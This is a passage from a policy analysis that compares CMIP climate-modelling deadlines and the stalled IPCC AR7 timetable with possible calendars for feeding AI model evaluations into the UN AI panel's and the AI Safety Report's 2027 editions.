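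| Chance for others to recheck | good if the tasks and records are public | good, for the same reason | mostly limited to other institutes | poor |

Under their existing mandates, report authors could use published research, a joint paper from the institutes or the results of a call for published data. If an outside organisation issued the call, as a group of scientists did for AR7, a government that disliked the call could not easily accuse the UN panel of doing research.

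The institutes might need new instructions from their governments, because testing models for national officials is a different job from publishing results for an international report. An intermediary would need a founding agreement that set out who could see the data, what the intermediary could release and what would happen if a developer withdrew. If the UN panel wanted to hold confidential results itself, the General Assembly would probably have to widen the panel's mandate. The AI Safety Report has no General Assembly mandate to change, but its writers would have to explain why readers should believe figures that no outsider could check.

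The best first step is a call for published results, because it needs no new institution and would show which details are missing. The institutes could add tests that require a developer's help. An intermediary is worth the effort mainly for dangerous capabilities in unreleased models, where there may otherwise be no information.

None of these arrangements would let the authors print a named score for an unreleased model if its developer objected. A legislature would have to require such scores to be published. California, for example, could add the score on a specified test to the risk summaries it already requires.

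## What report deadlines cost and how evaluation rounds could fit them

Whichever route they take, evaluation results have to reach a report's authors before the text closes to changes. A request for evaluations therefore needs a deadline, but climate modellers have found that deadlines can do harm as well as good.

### The rush to be in AR6

For CMIP6, groups of scientists could propose their own comparison projects, for example on how the carbon cycle interacts with the climate. CMIP's organisers endorsed 22 of them. Each project wanted climate centres to run particular experiments and save particular output. The organisers combined the requests to try to help, but according to Dunne and colleagues, this made them look like a monolithic demand. Combining them also tied all 22 projects to one timetable, because they shared the same input data and master list of output.

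Centres could decline most of this work, but they were eager to finish all their simulations in time for AR6, including many that could have waited. A carbon cycle study is almost as useful if it appears a year after an IPCC report, whereas a scenario run that misses the report loses one of its main uses. Dunne and colleagues conclude that the rush conflated the timetables of research, assessment and climate services.

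The AR6 deadline made all 22 projects urgent at once, but that many projects would have been a heavy load on any schedule. Nobody has measured how much of the strain came from the deadline and how much from the number of projects.

### The Assessment Fast Track

CMIP7 sorts experiments by how soon they are needed. The core experiments, called the DECK, remain compulsory for any centre taking part. They now include the simulation of the climate since 1850, which CMIP6 also required but listed separately. The organisers also added three short atmosphere-only runs, which CMIP6 had only encouraged. These measure the initial push that a change such as extra carbon dioxide gives each model.

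The Assessment Fast Track comes next, and it takes individual experiments from the comparison projects instead of adopting whole projects. According to CMIP, a task team proposed a first list in September 2023 and consulted the modelling centres and the wider community twice. The final list went to CMIP's parent working group in March 2024. Every experiment on the list is optional, so a centre can run the scenarios and skip the rest.

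Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Guest post*, count 40 comparison projects that now work with CMIP on their own timetables. CMIP offers them input data, technical standards and a place in the archive, but no longer tries to fit them into one schedule.

CMIP also asked centres to start the Fast Track with the scenarios for high and very low emissions, because scientists who study regional climate, ice sheets and the effects of warming need the output for their own models before they can contribute to AR7. These two scenarios lie near opposite ends of the emissions range, so a centre that runs out of time after them will still have covered most of that range.

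If centres may skip any Fast Track experiment, some experiments will probably have fewer models to compare. This drawback seems acceptable, since an overloaded centre would have skipped or delayed something anyway.

### Late inputs and a short time for analysis

Even with a shorter list, the date was still not easy to meet, because centres depend on other people's work before they can start or publish their own. CMIP IPO's *CMIP7 Updates for modelling groups* (2026), a running bulletin from CMIP's project office, records the delays. In October 2025 the office announced that all the input data for simulating the past were ready, and it expected centres to start publishing results before the end of the year, but the new version of the archive was not ready for them. Its opening moved to 11 May 2026 and then to 1 June, and on 4 June the office announced that the archive could take CMIP7 data.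 The inputs for the first two scenarios were planned for January but were not complete until April.

Some of the inputs also contained mistakes. In February, the office told centres that the historical ozone data did not join up properly with the data for the pre-industrial control run. The corrected version contained about 10% more ozone. The office asked centres that had already run historical simulations with the old data to repeat them "if possible", and told those that could not to seek advice on which ozone data to use for simulations of the future. CMIP's leaders could have kept the models strictly comparable by insisting on new runs from every centre, but some centres would then have delivered late or dropped out.

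In November 2025, around 14 centres said they intended to deliver the first two scenarios by 1 July 2026. A project that compares models of climate impacts was waiting for these scenarios. In April its coordinators wrote to the centres that they had "not yet given up the hope" of contributing to AR7, and asked for any finished simulations of the past so they could at least start preparing.

EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026), a seminar announcement from a European ocean and climate modelling project, suggests that some CMIP7 results were in the archive by mid-November and others had yet to arrive. Dingley and colleagues had expected more than 30 centres to contribute in all, and CMIP recommended that they publish most of their data by the end of the year.

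That leaves little time for analysis. CLIVAR, an international research programme on the ocean and climate, is holding a three-day workshop from 6 January 2027 for scientists to analyse whatever CMIP7 simulations are available. It hopes the workshop will lead to papers before what it calls "the IPCC AR7 deadline" of 15 March 2027, about nine weeks later. For CMIP6, scientists had at least two years between the first data and the date by which journals had to accept papers for AR6's physical-science volume. The March date may be only for submitting papers, which would allow extra months for peer review, but the analysis would still have to be quick.

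### A report without an agreed date

The IPCC's governments have not yet agreed when AR7 will come out. In October 2026, at a meeting in Addis Ababa, they failed to agree for the sixth time. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), one group of countries wants all three volumes in time for the second Global Stocktake, which ends at the UN climate summit in late 2028. Others want at least one volume to come out later. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in asking for the volumes on impacts and on limiting climate change to come out after the stocktake.

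The countries that want a later date say governments need more time to review the drafts. Both sides appeal to the interests of developing countries, according to *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport, 2025). The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, so finishing everything in 2028 would give them about three years. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state, who opposes the delay, called it a "travesty". A former IPCC author told Carbon Brief, in *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*, that opposing a deadline was a tactic for playing down climate science. Even if the request for more review time is sincere, it could still have that effect, because a report that comes out after the stocktake cannot influence it.

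Delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the choice to four timetables, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Limiting climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

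The dispute has also affected the IPCC's budget. In October 2025, Saudi Arabia objected even to taking note of the budget forecasts for later years, because it thought they would prejudge the timetable. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed on a budget for 2027 at an online session in the first week of December 2026, but put off the timetable until their March meeting in Singapore. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that all three volumes could come out by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. Options 1 and 4 may therefore no longer be possible.

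CMIP's organisers say they can't set a final timetable for the core experiments or the Fast Track until the IPCC approves the date of the physical-science volume. Their published schedule is a "live document" that had reached its third version by July 2025. Dingley and colleagues describe how hard it is to work towards a moving deadline.

Scientists who model impacts bear most of this uncertainty. The four options all put the physical-science volume, which uses CMIP most directly, in April or May 2028, but their dates for the impacts volume vary by nine months. Impact modellers can't start until they have the climate centres' output, and they don't know whether they will get the extra nine months. They have to plan for the earliest date or risk missing the report.

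Governments agreed the timetables for AR5 and AR6 with little difficulty, but disagreement is a risk for any report whose date they must settle by consensus. The UN panel on AI is less exposed because its founding resolution requires a summary report every year and governments do not approve the text, though the report's date still depends on when governments hold the Global Dialogue. The AI Safety Report has come out ahead of summits whose hosts choose the dates. An organisation that designs a shared evaluation for either report would be wise to keep its own calendar and deliver the results it has when a report is due.

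### How quickly AI results go out of date

AR6's physical-science volume came out about six months after its cut-off date. The AI reports have been quicker. Writing on the first full edition of the AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024, and the report came out on 29 January 2025. In those eight weeks OpenAI announced o3, which did much better than its predecessors on several hard tests, and Bengio added a note about it. The UN panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, so the text cannot have been closed for long. The panel's first thematic brief came out about two months after the attack it covered.

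The evidence also gets older while readers wait for the next edition. The AI Safety Report's second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, a year after the first. By the time the first Key Update came out on 15 October 2025, the newest evidence in the series was more than ten months old.

A simple formula gives an idea of what such delays mean. If some measure of capability doubles every D months, and a report uses results that are L months old, the best models are ahead of the report by a factor of

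2^(L/D).

METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 3.2 in six months and about 10 in twelve. If the best model could manage eight-hour tasks when the authors closed their text, the best model at publication six months later would manage tasks of about 25 hours.

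The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. The table compares METR's figure with the two in the UN panel's preliminary report, which gave 4.6 months for the recent trend and 6.6 months for the earlier one. The last row is for a report that closes two months before publication and stays in use for a year.

| Age of the results | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.6 months | Every 6.6 months |
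|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 10.1 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| 14 months | 14.8 | 8.2 | 4.4 |

These factors apply only to METR's measure, which is based largely on software tasks. A model that can complete tasks ten times as long is not ten times as dangerous or as useful to a hospital. Scores on an ordinary benchmark can't keep doubling, because they stop at 100%. Progress also comes in steps, so a result can stay current for two months and then go out of date the day a developer releases a new model.

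Old results also differ in how useful they remain. If a model could find a certain kind of software flaw last year, authors can usually assume that this year's best models can too, and can report the old score as a minimum. They can't treat a good safety test result as a minimum, because the developer's next model may have weaker safeguards, or none that work on its new abilities.

### A calendar for the 2027 report

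The UN panel's first comprehensive report is due to go to the Global Dialogue in May 2027. The two calendars below count back from an assumed deadline of 1 May. They also assume that editing takes a month and that an outside evaluation organisation runs the tests, since the panel does not. In a yearly round, testers evaluate all the models at once and then stop until the following year. With a standing core test, they run a small set of tasks on each frontier model soon after its release and publish short updates every four months. The dates in both calendars are illustrative, since nobody has announced such a programme.

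| Step | Yearly round | Standing core test |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol fixed | 15 January 2027 | 15 January 2027, then revised once a year |
| Models chosen | every frontier model on sale on 31 January | every frontier model on sale by 31 March, then each new one |
| Tests run | February | within two weeks of a model's release |
| Results checked | 1 to 24 March | within one more week |
| Text frozen | 31 March | 31 March, except for a table of scores that stays open until 21 April |
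| Report ready | 1 May | 1 May |
| Next results | May 2028 | September 2027, January 2028 and May 2028 |

From early December, the organisers would have less than six weeks to settle the protocol for the 2027 report. CMIP took about six months to settle its Fast Track list, even though most of the experiments already existed in some form. A new AI protocol that took as long would be ready in June 2027, after that report. For 2027, the organisers could therefore run only a trial using an existing public test, a fixed test setup and models already on sale. A purpose-built protocol would have to wait for the 2028 report, and work on it would need to start by the middle of 2027.

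February is also a bad month to ask developers for help. New York's reporting law and the White House accord both give them new work in January, and the same few people in each company probably handle both. Climate centres had a similar problem in CMIP6, where each request was reasonable but they all arrived together. A trial on released models avoids most of this problem because testers can run it without the developers.

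### What each calendar gains and loses

The main advantage of a yearly round is that testers can work more carefully. They have more than three weeks to check the results, compared with one week for the standing test, and they can compare all the models before anyone publishes a score. They can also write new questions each year and keep them private until the round begins, so developers have less chance to train their models on them. Evaluators can borrow staff and computing time for two months instead of paying for them all year.

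Its results go out of date quickly, though. The models are chosen on 31 January, three months before the report comes out, and METR's measure grows by a factor of 1.8 in that time. If the next report also appears in May, readers will have nothing newer for a year, by which point the results will be 15 months old and the factor will be 18. The standing test's newest results are one month old on publication and at most five months old before the next update, giving factors of 1.2 and 2.6.

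A standing test also makes mistakes less disruptive. CMIP's ozone error was awkward because centres had to choose between repeating their runs and meeting the deadline. If testers found a similar error in a standing test in April, they could leave out the affected scores and publish corrected ones in September. In a yearly round, they would be under pressure to publish the affected scores with a warning, because corrected ones would have to wait a year.

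The table that stays open after the text closes is the weakest part of the standing calendar. A model released in late March might score so well or so badly that its results contradict a sentence the panel's 40 members agreed on before the end of the month. The members could reduce this risk by stating in the text which models each conclusion covers. They would still have to trust the testers to make the last addition to their report, and some might reasonably refuse. In that case, the late scores could go into a thematic brief a few weeks later.

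When the same tasks run all year, the questions gradually leak, so testers need a reserve of unused ones. After each yearly revision, they also have to rerun some older models so that the old and new scores can be compared. All of this needs steady funding, which the climate scientists who want a standing service have not yet found either.

### Releases timed around the test

A fixed date gives developers a reason to move their releases. Suppose a developer has a model ready at the end of January and suspects it will do badly on a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests. If the developer releases the model on 1 February instead of 30 January, a yearly round will not include it until May 2028. Meanwhile, the report will describe the developer's previous model, which may have had better safeguards.

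With the standing test, the result for a model released on 1 February would still appear in the May report. To miss that report, the developer would have to wait until April, and the result would then come out in September. Two months is a long time to delay a release just to postpone the result by four months, when rivals release new models every few months.

A developer with an impressive model might instead rush the release to get into the report, and cut short its own safety testing. Climate centres also hurried to be in AR6, but a rushed climate simulation only has to be run again, while customers start using a rushed AI release at once.

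Competition will decide most launch dates, because a major release matters far more to a company than a line in a UN report. But a company can easily move a launch by two days, so the organisers of a yearly round should expect some launches to be timed around the qualifying day. They could choose that day at random from January and February and announce it only afterwards. They could also list important models released since then, marked as untested, so that readers would know what the comparison left out.

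Testers should also buy access to the version the public uses. Otherwise a developer could supply a specially cautious version for the test and sell a different one.

### Dividing the tests between them

The organisers could schedule different tests on different calendars. Based on CMIP7's design, they could put a few tests that take little work to run in a standing core and more demanding ones in an optional yearly list. The core would contain only tests that outsiders can run on commercially available models, because nobody can require developers to take part the way CMIP requires centres to run the DECK. Measures of task length and of how often models refuse harmful requests would qualify.

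The yearly list would hold tests that need a developer's help or long preparation, such as tests for biological misuse with the safeguards turned off. Two weeks is too short for these tests, and their results go out of date more slowly if the authors report them as a minimum. Each summer, the UN panel or the AI Safety Report's writers could say which of these tests would help them most, giving developers and government institutes until January to prepare.

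Evaluators would do all their other work on their own schedules. A researcher with a new way to detect deception should not have to finish it by March to be taken seriously. If the report's authors say so when they publish their list, they will avoid repeating the mistake of CMIP6.
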